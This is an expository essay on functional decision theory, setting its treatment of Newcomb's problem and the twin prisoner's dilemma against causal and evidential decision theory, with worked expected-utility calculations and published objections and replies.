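# Functional decision theory on Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma

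## The two problems and the causal answer to them

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of what it is rational for an agent to do, given her beliefs and goals. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed it in *Functional Decision Theory* as a rival to two older theories. On causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should judge an act by what it would cause. On evidential decision theory (EDT), she should judge it by how good an outcome she would expect if she learned that she had done it. On FDT, she should instead judge the possible outputs of her decision function, the rule that takes her beliefs and goals and returns a choice. She should choose the output that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output.

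The three theories agree in most ordinary decisions. They disagree when something the agent cares about is correlated with her choice but not caused by it, for example when someone has predicted what she will do. Two thought experiments, Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma, have become the standard tests.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem comes from William Newcomb, a physicist in California. According to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), the philosopher Robert Nozick heard it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend, David Kruskal of Princeton. Nozick published it in 1969 and wrote that people split almost evenly over the answer, with many on each side thinking the other side silly.

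In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent stands in front of two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy in similar cases has already made a prediction about her. If the predictor expected her to leave the $1,000 behind, there is $1,000,000 in the opaque box; otherwise there is nothing. The predictor has since left, and the agent knows all of this. (Nozick's original gives no percentage. His predictor is a being that has never, so far as the chooser knows, got a choice wrong.)

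| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dollars here stand for utility, a measure of how much the agent values an outcome, so an extra thousand is worth as much to her when she is rich as when she is poor.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the agent knows that her opponent is a twin who reasons the same way she does. The two sit in separate rooms, and neither can affect what the other does. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing.

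These are the same payoffs as in Newcomb's problem. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) used them to argue that the two puzzles are one, and he credited the idea of a dilemma between twins to Nozick.

### Two readings of "if I did this"

All three theories say that an agent should choose the act with the highest expected utility. To calculate an act's expected utility, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability it would have if she did the act, then adds up the results. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. For her, passing after studying is worth 1, failing after studying is worth −8, passing without studying is worth 5, and failing without studying is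 worth −2. Studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has an expected utility of 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

A student might talk herself out of studying by reasoning that she will either pass or fail, and that in both cases she has more fun if she doesn't study. This is a mistake because studying changes her chance of passing. Each side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem accuses the other of a similar mistake.

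The dispute is over how to read the phrase "if she did the act". An evidential decision theorist reads it as a conditional probability, the probability of the outcome given that she does the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* uses the example of a coin of unknown bias to explain why a causal theorist finds this reading unsatisfactory. Heads on the first toss is evidence that the second will also land heads, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. A conditional probability reflects both this kind of evidence and causal influence, and the causal theorist wants to count only the influence.

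Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets the two formulas side by side:

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × D(S)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × D(S)

Each S is a possible outcome of act A, and D(S) is how desirable that outcome is. P(S | A) is the probability of S given A. The arrow in the second formula stands for the counterfactual "if I were to do A, then S would come about", and the agent uses the probability that this counterfactual is true. Allan Gibbard and William Harper published the causal formula in 1978, developing a suggestion by Robert Stalnaker. The two formulas give the same answer for the exam, since studying is correlated with passing only because it helps cause it.

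### The causal case for taking both boxes

Consider how a follower of CDT reasons in front of the boxes. The predictor has gone, and nothing the agent does now can put money into the opaque box or take it out. Let p be the chance that the box is full. Since her act can't change p, the same p goes into both sums:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $0 = $1,000,000p

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = $1,000,000p + $1,000

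Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is. An agent who is nearly sure that the box is full, with p at 0.99, compares $990,000 with $991,000. One who is nearly sure that it is empty, with p at 0.01, compares $10,000 with $11,000. She doesn't need to know p at all. Two-boxing dominates one-boxing, which means that it is never worse and sometimes better, with everything the choice does not affect held fixed. (Here it is better every time.)

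The causal theorist denies that this argument repeats the lazy student's mistake. The student held fixed something that her studying would have influenced, whereas the choice in Newcomb's problem can no longer influence the contents of the box.

Redrawing the table does not remove two-boxing's $1,000 advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a version with the columns "prediction right" and "prediction wrong". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or $0, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither row dominates the other. But the prediction has already been made, so the agent's choice determines whether it is right, and the columns no longer have the same probability for both acts. If she one-boxes, the prediction is right exactly when the box is full, which has probability p. If she two-boxes, it is right exactly when the box is empty, which has probability 1 − p. Calculating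 with these probabilities gives the same two totals as above, $1,000 apart.

Schwarz argues for two-boxing without algebra. Suppose the agent has a friend who helped fill the boxes and has promised to signal which choice would be better for her. If the opaque box is empty, the friend will signal "take both", so that the agent gets $1,000 rather than nothing. If it is full, the friend will also signal "take both", because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The agent therefore knows the advice in advance, and it would be odd to refuse what she knows a well-informed friend would advise, even if she has no such friend.

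Some philosophers hold that one-boxing is plainly right if the predictor is infallible, because the choice is then between $1,000,000 and $1,000. The causal reply, which the encyclopedia credits to Howard Sobel, is that an agent who one-boxes is certain to get $1,000,000 but would still have done better by taking both boxes. This is harder to accept than it was with a 99% accurate predictor, because nobody can collect the better result, $1,001,000, unless the infallible predictor has made a mistake. A committed causal theorist accepts it anyway, because for them the question was always what the act would add to the money already in place.

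### The causal case for defecting

The same reasoning applies to the twin prisoner's dilemma. Let q be the probability that the twin cooperates. The agent is in a separate room and can't affect q, so cooperating is worth $1,000,000q in expectation and defecting is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. The agent therefore defects. The twin reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets $1,000.

The size of the stakes makes no difference. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers two identical deterministic programs that each get 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If q is the probability that the other program cooperates, the causal calculation values cooperation at 2q and defection at 2q + 1. Soares and Fallenstein think this is the wrong way to choose, but they agree with the causal theorist about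 one nearby case. Someone who could rewrite the agent's program after it had been copied, but before either program played, should make it defect, because the change would not affect the copy.

In *Causal decision theory*, Joyce (2016) gives the standard argument that a prisoner serves less time by ratting, whether Twin rats or stays silent. Lewis would defect no matter how alike the two players were, or how certain they were of making the same choice. He held that their likeness indicates what the other player will probably do but doesn't let the agent influence her choice.

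Many philosophers share this view. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers collected the opinions of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on a hundred questions. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results* reports that, of the 1,071 who took a position on Newcomb's problem or felt familiar enough with it to answer, 39% favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Among the 48 decision theorists in that group, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. The figures can't show whether this is because the specialists are right or because people who find CDT attractive are more likely to take up decision theory.

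### Lewis's two conditionals

Intelligent people look at the same table and find opposite answers obvious. Lewis returned to this disagreement in 1981 in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* and traced it to two kinds of "if" sentence. One-boxers, he writes, go by indicative conditionals: "if I take one box I will be a millionaire", and if I take both I will not. Two-boxers like himself go by counterfactual ones: "If I took only one box, I would be poorer by a thousand".

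Both sentences can be true together. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with a sensible person who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she picked up the $1, we will suspect she had a good reason, perhaps that a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she picked up the $100, we can say that she would have been $99 poorer had she picked up the $1 instead. Only the second thought helps her choose. Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Lewis at least that a choice should rest on counterfactuals.

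It is hard to say which counterfactuals should count. Lewis relies on normal ones and excludes "back-tracking" ones, which reason from a supposed present to a different past. An example is "if I were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, so the million would be there." Without this exclusion, his case for two-boxing may fail. Dorst argues that a reliable predictor must also be reliable in nearby possible situations. If so, "if I took only one box, the million would be there" is true, and with a perfect predictor Gibbard and Harper's formula favours one-boxing by 100 to 10, on a scale where $1,000,000 counts for 100 and $1,000 for 10.

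Dorst argues that the past can depend on a choice without being caused by it, so he doesn't claim that the agent causes the money to appear. For example, if someone goes to the zoo today, then it was true a year ago that she was a year away from going to the zoo. A causal theorist can fairly answer that this "fact about last year" is really a fact about today, while the presence of a million dollars in a box is not. She can also drop the counterfactual formula, as Lewis did in his own version of CDT, and include the causal facts directly in the list of possible states. Either way, she needs a reason for holding the prediction fixed while she imagines changing the act.

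### The other theory that takes one box

EDT already recommends one-boxing and cooperating, the verdicts for which FDT is known. Given one-boxing, the opaque box is 99% likely to be full, so a follower of EDT values one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. She values two-boxing at 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. She also cooperates with her twin, because her own cooperation is strong evidence that the twin is cooperating too. EDT recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is much less accurate. At accuracy r, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000r and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000(1 − r) + $1,000, so one-boxing is better once r exceeds 0.5005, the threshold that Lewis gives for these stakes.

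A medical example shows a drawback of EDT. Schwarz imagines a person who believes that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a single gene causes both cancer and the wish to smoke. She assigns a value of 1 to smoking, which she enjoys, and −10 to cancer. If she puts her chance of cancer at 80% given that she smokes and 20% given that she doesn't, smoking scores −7 under EDT and abstaining scores −2. So under EDT she gives up something she enjoys, with no benefit to her health, because smoking would be evidence that she has the gene. Most causal theorists think one-boxing is the same mistake.

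Yudkowsky and Soares want to take one box and cooperate with the twin without being led into this. They describe a follower of CDT as asking which physical act of hers would cause the best outcome, and a follower of EDT as asking which act would be the best news. A follower of FDT asks, "Which output of this decision procedure causes the best outcome?"

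## How functional decision theory arrives at one box

To answer that question, an agent has to know what depends on the output of her decision procedure. Her act does, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a good prediction of her act does too, even if the predictor made it long ago.

### Two calculators

When two physical systems compute the same function, what both do depends on its output. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence and illustrate it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design, but if both work properly, both display 7336. Neither affects the other. They agree because they compute the same function, which has only one value for those inputs.

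The relation tolerates some error. A cosmic ray might make a calculator malfunction, so someone who reads 7336 on one calculator can be fairly sure, but not certain, of what the other displays. The relation also doesn't require a shared history. Any two calculators on Earth probably share some causes, but if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree.

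Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays, a different display would have led to a different note. A coincidence is not subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has some representation of how the agent decides, such as a mental model, a set of notes or a computer simulation. If the representation is accurate, it yields the choice the agent will make. The predictor's rare mistakes are like a calculator giving the wrong sum because a cosmic ray hit it. An agent who follows FDT therefore doesn't imagine her choice being different while the prediction stays the same, just as she doesn't imagine 6288 + 1048 having one sum this week and another next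 week.

### One formula with two points of intervention

Yudkowsky and Soares write CDT and FDT in nearly the same way:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

P stands for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph, x for what she has observed, and E(V | …) for the expected value of the outcome. In the graph, each arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it. The "do" operator, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates every variable that can be reached from it along the arrows, and leaves the rest unchanged.

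A follower of CDT sets the variable for her physical act, while a follower of FDT sets the variable for the output of her decision function. FDT(P, G, x) appears on both sides of the FDT formula, but this isn't circular, because on the right it is only a label in her model for an output she has yet to work out. The two formulas also treat observations differently, but that doesn't matter here because the agent sees nothing informative before she chooses.

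In the causal theorist's graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's predisposition to one-box or two-box influences both her act and the prediction. The prediction determines the contents of the opaque box, and the act and the contents together determine her payoff. Setting her act to "one box" affects the payoff but not the prediction, so the probability that the opaque box is full stays the same, and two-boxing has an expected payoff $1,000 higher.

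In the FDT graph, the output of the decision function takes the place of the predisposition. The agent now makes her change at the top, and it travels down both branches, to the act and to the prediction. With a 99% accurate predictor, the box is 99% likely to be full if the output is "one box" and 1% likely to be full if it is "two boxes". A follower of EDT uses the same probabilities, so the totals are the same as hers: $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. The FDT agent therefore takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for one-boxing under EDT, which is a slip for $990,000.)

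The predictor can be much less accurate than this. Let m be the probability that the box is full if the function outputs "one box", and n the probability that it is full if the function outputs "two boxes". One-boxing is worth $1,000,000m and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000n + $1,000, so one-boxing is better whenever m − n is greater than 0.001. If the predictor is right with probability r whichever way the agent chooses, m − n is 2r − 1, so one-boxing is better when r is above 50.05%, the same threshold as for EDT.

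But in FDT, the agent finds m and n by changing the output in her graph, not from frequencies among past players. Even if the predictor has an excellent record, m and n are equal unless its predictions depend on that output. Several of the objections below rely on this difference.

### Leaving $1,000 beside a box that is probably full

An agent who knows she follows FDT can foresee that she will take one box, so she is about 99% sure that it contains the million. Why doesn't she take the extra $1,000 as well?

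A causal theorist would use that 99% chance of a full box in both calculations and find two-boxing worth $1,000 more. The FDT agent can't do this, because her 99% depends on the output being "one box". When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines a different output, for which the box would probably be empty, so two-boxing is still worth only $11,000 to her.

She compares her options by intervening in her model of the world, which does not change the money in the actual box. When she changes her choice in the model, the prediction changes with it. She can reason this way without believing that her choice sends a signal into the past.

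The dominance argument for two-boxing holds the prediction fixed while varying the agent's act. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum remains 7336. FDT instead holds fixed the link between the agent's function and the prediction, so switching from one box to two makes her worse off. They add that what counts as dominance depends on what a theory holds fixed, so dominance can't be a neutral test between theories.

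In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a 2018 blog post based on his referee report on the paper, Schwarz denies that causal theorists imagine anything so incoherent. When they ask what would happen if a two-boxer took one box, they imagine her decision function outputting "one box" too. They hold fixed only what the predictor did earlier. This situation is possible if the predictor is wrong 1% of the time, so the calculator comparison doesn't refute the causal argument. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger case when they say that dominance can't settle the dispute, since the two sides disagree about whether to hold the prediction fixed.

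### Where FDT parts from EDT

So far FDT and EDT have earned the same payoffs. They differ in the smoking lesion problem, a version of the earlier medical example that uses the numbers from Newcomb's problem and replaces the gene with an arterial lesion. Of those who have the lesion, 99% develop a fatal cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

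Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a follower of EDT can reuse her calculation from Newcomb's problem in the smoking lesion problem by changing the labels. "Two boxes" becomes "smoke" and "box empty" becomes "dead", so she refrains from smoking for the same reason that she took one box. A follower of CDT can relabel his graph too, and he smokes. The FDT agent has to draw a new graph. Her decision function had an arrow to the prediction in Newcomb's problem, but it has no arrow to the cancer, because the lesion doesn't model her reasoning. She calculates the same chance of cancer whether she smokes or refrains, so she smokes.

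The smoking lesion problem is weaker evidence against EDT than it looks, and Yudkowsky and Soares call it "badly confused". Defenders of EDT reply with the tickle defence: if the lesion works by giving people a taste for smoking, an agent who notices that taste in herself learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting a cigarette. Blocking this defence requires assuming that the agent doesn't know her own desires.

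A case about termites avoids the difficulty. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) imagine an agent who has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and writes to her demanding $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if the house has no termites and she will pay, or if it has termites and she will refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying would prove that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays, even if she knows her own mind perfectly. An FDT agent reasons that her output affects whether she gets such a letter, but not whether the house has termites. If t is the probability of termites, paying costs her $1,000,000t + $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000t, so she refuses.

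Yudkowsky and Soares also distinguish Newcomb's problem from the smoking lesion without using a graph. Suppose a follower of CDT can bind herself to taking one box before the predictor makes the prediction. She does so, because it makes the million far more likely. If she can instead bind herself to not smoking before the cancer spreads, she declines, because she would lose the pleasure of smoking and her chance of survival would stay the same. So even by the standards of CDT, the two problems differ in some way that matters to a decision.

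A causal theorist can agree and attribute the difference to timing. A commitment made before the prediction helps cause the predictor to fill the box, while taking one box afterwards does not. The pair of offers is therefore a reply to those who treat one-boxing and refusing to smoke as the same mistake, but it doesn't show that an agent who never made the commitment should act as if she had.

### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

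When an agent who will take one box considers taking two, FDT requires her to suppose that a mathematical function returns a value it does not return. This supposition is logically impossible, which makes it a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from counterpossibles, and they call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

Schwarz thinks that having to suppose a mathematical falsehood may be fatal to FDT. Mathematicians do suppose falsehoods, such as that there is a largest prime, but they do so to derive a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If the agent reasons this way, she can conclude that the opaque box would be empty if FDT recommended two-boxing, but also that it would contain a million dollars. Her probabilities would also become incoherent, because she presumably remains certain of elementary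 arithmetic while making the supposition, and some of that arithmetic entails that the supposition is false.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its denial is impossible. An FDT agent also needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a prediction would change if her function had a different output. The comparison with mathematicians works well for an agent who hasn't yet worked out what she will do, but less well for their own FDT agent, who is already almost certain that she will take one box and so has to suppose something she believes to be false.

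Schwarz asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of person who takes two boxes, which is possible, since such people exist. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) show that a similar approach works for Newcomb's problem. They add a variable for the agent's decision rule, treated as a physical fact about her that the prediction depends on. If she intervenes on the rule rather than on the act, she takes one box without supposing anything impossible. But the same change doesn't make her cooperate with her twin, because the twin's decision rule is not a physical effect of hers. FDT therefore needs counterpossibles less to support one-boxing than to support its claim that one principle covers both problems.

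Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they don't know how to define an operation for supposing a logical statement true, so they require someone to supply the graph of dependences as an input. They describe deriving this graph from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. MacDermott and colleagues compare FDT with the other theories on this point. A follower of EDT could watch similar agents face the same problem and record how they fare. A follower of CDT could assign acts to such agents at random, provided the predictor couldn't foresee the assignments. Nobody can yet say, even in principle, how a follower of FDT would find out what she needs to know.

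Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, applies this objection to Newcomb's problem itself. A realistic predictor runs a procedure similar but not identical to the agent's. The blogger thinks there is no fact of the matter about whether the predictor's function would also return a different value if the agent's did. One could ask instead what the agent would expect to find in the box on learning that her function outputs "two boxes", but that is a question about evidence, and it leads back to refusing harmless cigarettes. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply that defends FDT's verdicts, leaves this objection for others to answer.

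Abram Demski, himself a functional decision theorist, answered a similar complaint in his 2019 comments on William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He pointed out that CDT also takes its graph as given, and he doubts that causal structure is always easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays against an exact simulation of itself might more readily conclude that it controls the copy than that the two are causally independent. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks CDT needs no such input, but CDT still has an advantage. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that Pearl has given a compelling account of how to infer causes, and that nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence.

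### Predictors who run no copy

MacAskill objects that FDT fails to recommend one-boxing in most versions of Newcomb's problem. The predictor might go by nationality, if Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Or it might know how the agent has behaved in the past, or have painted the transparent box in her favourite colour, knowing that she will find it hard to leave behind. None of these predictors runs anything like the agent's decision function, so FDT would seem to treat the correlation between prediction and choice as merely statistical and recommend two-boxing.

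Levinstein and Soares accept this for some predictors. If 99% of blue-eyed people take two boxes and the predictor looks only at eye colour, a blue-eyed follower of FDT takes both. But they deny that the predictor has to run a copy. In another of their examples, Death knows which city a person will be in tomorrow, perhaps only from a reliable appointment book. Although the book contains no model of anyone's reasoning, they argue that it lists Damascus because the person's decision procedure outputs "stay in Damascus", so the entry depends on the output.

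The contrast is intuitive, but drawing it requires judging what would change if the function's output changed, and FDT has no general method for doing this. MacAskill's example of a predictor who relies on past behaviour shows the difficulty. The agent's record reflects the function she is now computing if she made her earlier choices in the same problem and by the same reasoning, but this is much less clear if the predictor has seen only how she shops.

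Demski is willing to take both boxes against the cruder predictors. He distinguishes problems in which the agent's choice is only evidence about the prediction from those in which the prediction depends on her function, and he sees no reason to one-box in every problem of the first kind. The dependence may also be partial. Suppose a tenth of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that influences their choice. If one of them chose differently, the rest of that tenth might too, which may or may not be enough to change what the predictor expects of Scots. MacAskill replies that two-boxing in these cases gives up much of the original motivation for FDT, because people who found one-boxing attractive didn't seem to care whether the predictor used a simulation or some other method.

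*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a defence from August 2025, makes the stronger claim that an accurate predictor has to model the agent's decision procedure, much as someone predicting a calculator's answer has to know that it does addition. On this view, the agent makes the same decision twice, once in the predictor's model and once in front of the boxes, and should choose accordingly. This is a vivid reason to take one box when the predictor simulates the agent, but it answers MacAskill's objection only by leaving out the other predictors he describes. Readers also disputed whether an FDT agent has to think that she might be the simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula requires only that the prediction depend on her output, so she doesn't have to.

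MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice changes at an arbitrary point. If a mindless physical process both makes people inclined to one-box and puts money in their boxes, FDT recommends two-boxing. But if that process gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a predictor examining the agent and filling the box, a tiny physical change somewhere along the way switches the recommendation to one-boxing.

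Demski replies that every theory based on expected value has such switches. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a small change can reverse the advice, and a small change in the probability of one causal structure can likewise reverse CDT's advice. The calculations for FDT support him if dependence comes in degrees. As the predictor becomes cruder, the gap between m and n narrows, and the advice changes when the gap reaches 0.001, where the two options are worth the same. If dependence is instead all or nothing, the value of an option can jump, and MacAskill's complaint stands. Nobody can say whether dependence comes in degrees without an account of the relation.

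*Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory*, published in July 2026, does without counterpossibles. Its agent starts with the act that CDT recommends. She then searches for processes whose results match her own decisions, using ordinary methods such as inspecting code or testing the predictor's record in randomised trials. For each match, she works out what she would gain by choosing for both herself and the process, allowing for the chance that the match isn't real. If that joint choice beats the act CDT recommends, she makes it, and otherwise she follows CDT.

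The essay accepts that the advice switches more than once. The agent takes both boxes against a predictor who goes by nationality. She usually does the same against a shrewd human judge of character, who usually foresees it, so she leaves with $1,000. She takes one box against a predictor who simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is inside the simulation, she takes one box there and two in reality. Accepting these switches makes the theory easier to apply, but it concedes much of MacAskill's objection about predictors who run no copy of the agent. An agent can face a human judge with an excellent record, find no match that she can exploit, and take both boxes for the same reason as a follower of CDT.

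## Why it cooperates with a copy, and how this compares with superrationality

The two players in the twin prisoner's dilemma are stipulated to reason in the same way and to know it. With a predictor, it can be unclear whether it runs anything like the agent's decision function.

An FDT agent therefore models the situation with a single variable for the output of the function she shares with her twin, and draws one arrow from it to her own act and another to her twin's. If she sets the variable to "cooperate", both twins cooperate and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets $1,000, so she cooperates. She doesn't consider the outcomes in which only one twin defects, because no single output produces them.

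In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, an agent who follows functional decision theory thinks, "The question is how this very course of reasoning should conclude." As in Newcomb's problem, she gains nothing by switching at the last minute, because if she changes her mind and defects, her twin does too, and each leaves with $1,000.

An FDT agent doesn't need to care about her twin to cooperate. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) also cooperates, but she might do the same if a gene, rather than shared reasoning, inclined both players towards the same choice. An FDT agent would defect in that case.

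### The twin as a predictor

Yudkowsky and Soares say that Newcomb's predictor in effect has a twin of the agent in her mind. Lewis made the reverse comparison in 1979, treating the other prisoner as a predictor.

In David Lewis's version of the dilemma, each prisoner may take $1,000 (defect) or leave it (cooperate), and each also gets $1,000,000 if the other leaves his thousand. Newcomb's problem differs only in the condition for getting the million, which is that someone predicted the agent would leave the thousand.

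Lewis argues that this difference is superficial. A prediction doesn't have to come before the choice, as long as the choice can't influence it. Nobody has to make a prediction at all, provided some process gives a result that would justify one. One way to predict what a person will do is to put a replica of her in the same situation and watch. The other prisoner is such a replica, so his leaving his thousand would justify predicting that she leaves hers. Each prisoner therefore faces a Newcomb problem, and the dilemma is "two Newcomb problems side by side".

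The replica can be a poor one. Let r be the probability that the twin makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice she makes:

Cooperating: r × $1,000,000

Defecting: r × $1,000 + (1 − r) × $1,001,000 = $1,001,000 − $1,000,000r

Cooperating is better when r is above 0.5005, the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem. A twin who tossed a coin would match her half the time, so at these stakes the twin only has to match her slightly more often than chance. As before, a follower of FDT counts only the matches that occur because the twin's choice depends on her function.

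The words "whichever choice she makes" are needed because of an objection from Howard Sobel, who maintains in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas* that only some prisoner's dilemmas are pairs of Newcomb problems. A prisoner might be nearly sure that he will defect and have separate grounds for being nearly sure that the other prisoner will too. He is then nearly sure that their choices will match, but if he learned that he was going to cooperate, he would still expect the other to defect. If he puts the chance that the other defects at 99% whichever choice he makes himself, cooperating is worth $10,000 and defecting $11,000, even by the evidential calculation. EDT and CDT then both recommend defecting, so the case lacks the conflict between them that makes Newcomb's problem interesting.

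Sobel's objection limits Lewis's general claim but does not apply to the twin case. Sobel counts a dilemma between psychological twins as a Newcomb problem because the twins reason alike, which links their choices. Lewis's defenders add that he had similar reasoning in mind, not just a high chance of matching choices.

José Luis Bermúdez has the opposite worry, that players who are sure of matching can't take the unmatched outcomes seriously and so are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, rejects this argument and sides with Lewis. The 50.05% threshold is one reason to agree with Lewis, since the two theories already conflict when the players are far from sure of matching. A follower of FDT could accept Bermúdez's point about perfect twins and still cooperate, because if only the matched outcomes are possible, she is choosing between $1,000,000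 and $1,000.

### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

Douglas Hofstadter, then a columnist for *Scientific American*, reached the same verdict in 1983 without a formal theory. In *Metamagical Themas*, Hofstadter (1985) describes a letter he sent to twenty friends, asking each to reply with C for "cooperate" or D for "defect". Each reply would count as that friend's move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators would get $3 each, and two defectors $1 each. If only one defected, the defector would get $5 and the cooperator nothing. Everyone would therefore earn $57 if all cooperated and $19 if all defected. He told them not to consult anyone, and to try to earn as much money as possible rather than to beat the others.

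Fourteen defected and six cooperated. Each defector earned $5 from each of the six cooperators and $1 from each of the other thirteen defectors, for a total of $43. Each cooperator earned $15.

Several defectors gave the causal argument. The physicist Sidney Nagel lost sleep because he wanted to cooperate, but he reasoned that his choice wouldn't affect anyone else's and that he might as well treat the others' choices as fixed. Martin Gardner said the problem was like Newcomb's paradox, and defected with regret. Hofstadter was no happier with the cooperators' reasons. Chris Morgan had tossed a coin, Charles Brenner didn't want to appear in an international journal as a defector, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it.

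Scott Buresh came closest to the answer Hofstadter wanted. He assumed that everyone else was having the same thoughts as he was, noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, and concluded that about a third of the players would cooperate. He then calculated that he would earn about three times as much by defecting, so he defected. Hofstadter objects that Buresh didn't consider that the other players, if they were like him, would make this last calculation too.

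### 507 divided by 13

Hofstadter starts his own argument with arithmetic. Two children in different American counties divide 507 by 13, and both get 39, although neither influences the other. If reasoning alone settles what to do in the dilemma, ideal reasoners should agree in the same way, so either all will cooperate or all will defect. Each prefers the $57 they get if all cooperate to the $19 they get if all defect, so each cooperates.

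Hofstadter calls players superrational if they are rational, rely on one another to be rational, rely on one another to rely on this, and so on. They needn't all act the same way. In another of his puzzles, twenty people may each claim a billion dollars, but a claimant gets the prize only if nobody else claims it. Superrational players each roll a twenty-sided die and claim only if one particular face comes up, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one of them claims. In a two-player dilemma with the payoffs from his letter, randomising doesn't help. If both players cooperate with probability p, each can expect 1 + 3p − p² dollars, which increases with p to a maximum of $3 at p = 1.

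Hofstadter knew that "if I choose C, everyone will choose C" sounds like a belief in "voodoo or sympathetic magic". He replies that the word "choose" is misleading, because players figure out their answer as schoolchildren figure out a division problem. Suppose sealed envelopes hold other people's answers to 507 ÷ 13, and after checking your work you change your own answer from 49 to 39. You now expect the envelopes to contain 39s, but you don't think the numbers inside have just changed. Similarly, a player who reasons her way from D to C changes what she expects the others to have written without changing their letters.

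This answers the charge of magic, but Hofstadter's comparison with arithmetic doesn't show that the players should cooperate. The schoolgirl writes 39 because it is the right quotient, not because she would like everyone to write 39. A causal theorist can agree that all ideal reasoners reach the same answer and still say that the answer is D. To reach cooperation, Hofstadter needs the further premise that a player should compare a world where reason dictates C with one where it dictates D, as though the question were still open. FDT makes that premise explicit by having the agent compare what would happen under each possible output of her decision function.

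### Shared rationality and a shared function

In an encyclopedia entry on superrationality, Demski and other contributors point out that Hofstadter never published a full theory. He accepted the economists' use of "rational" and coined "superrational" for what he meant. Yudkowsky shared Hofstadter's intuition but tried to reclaim the word "rational" for it.

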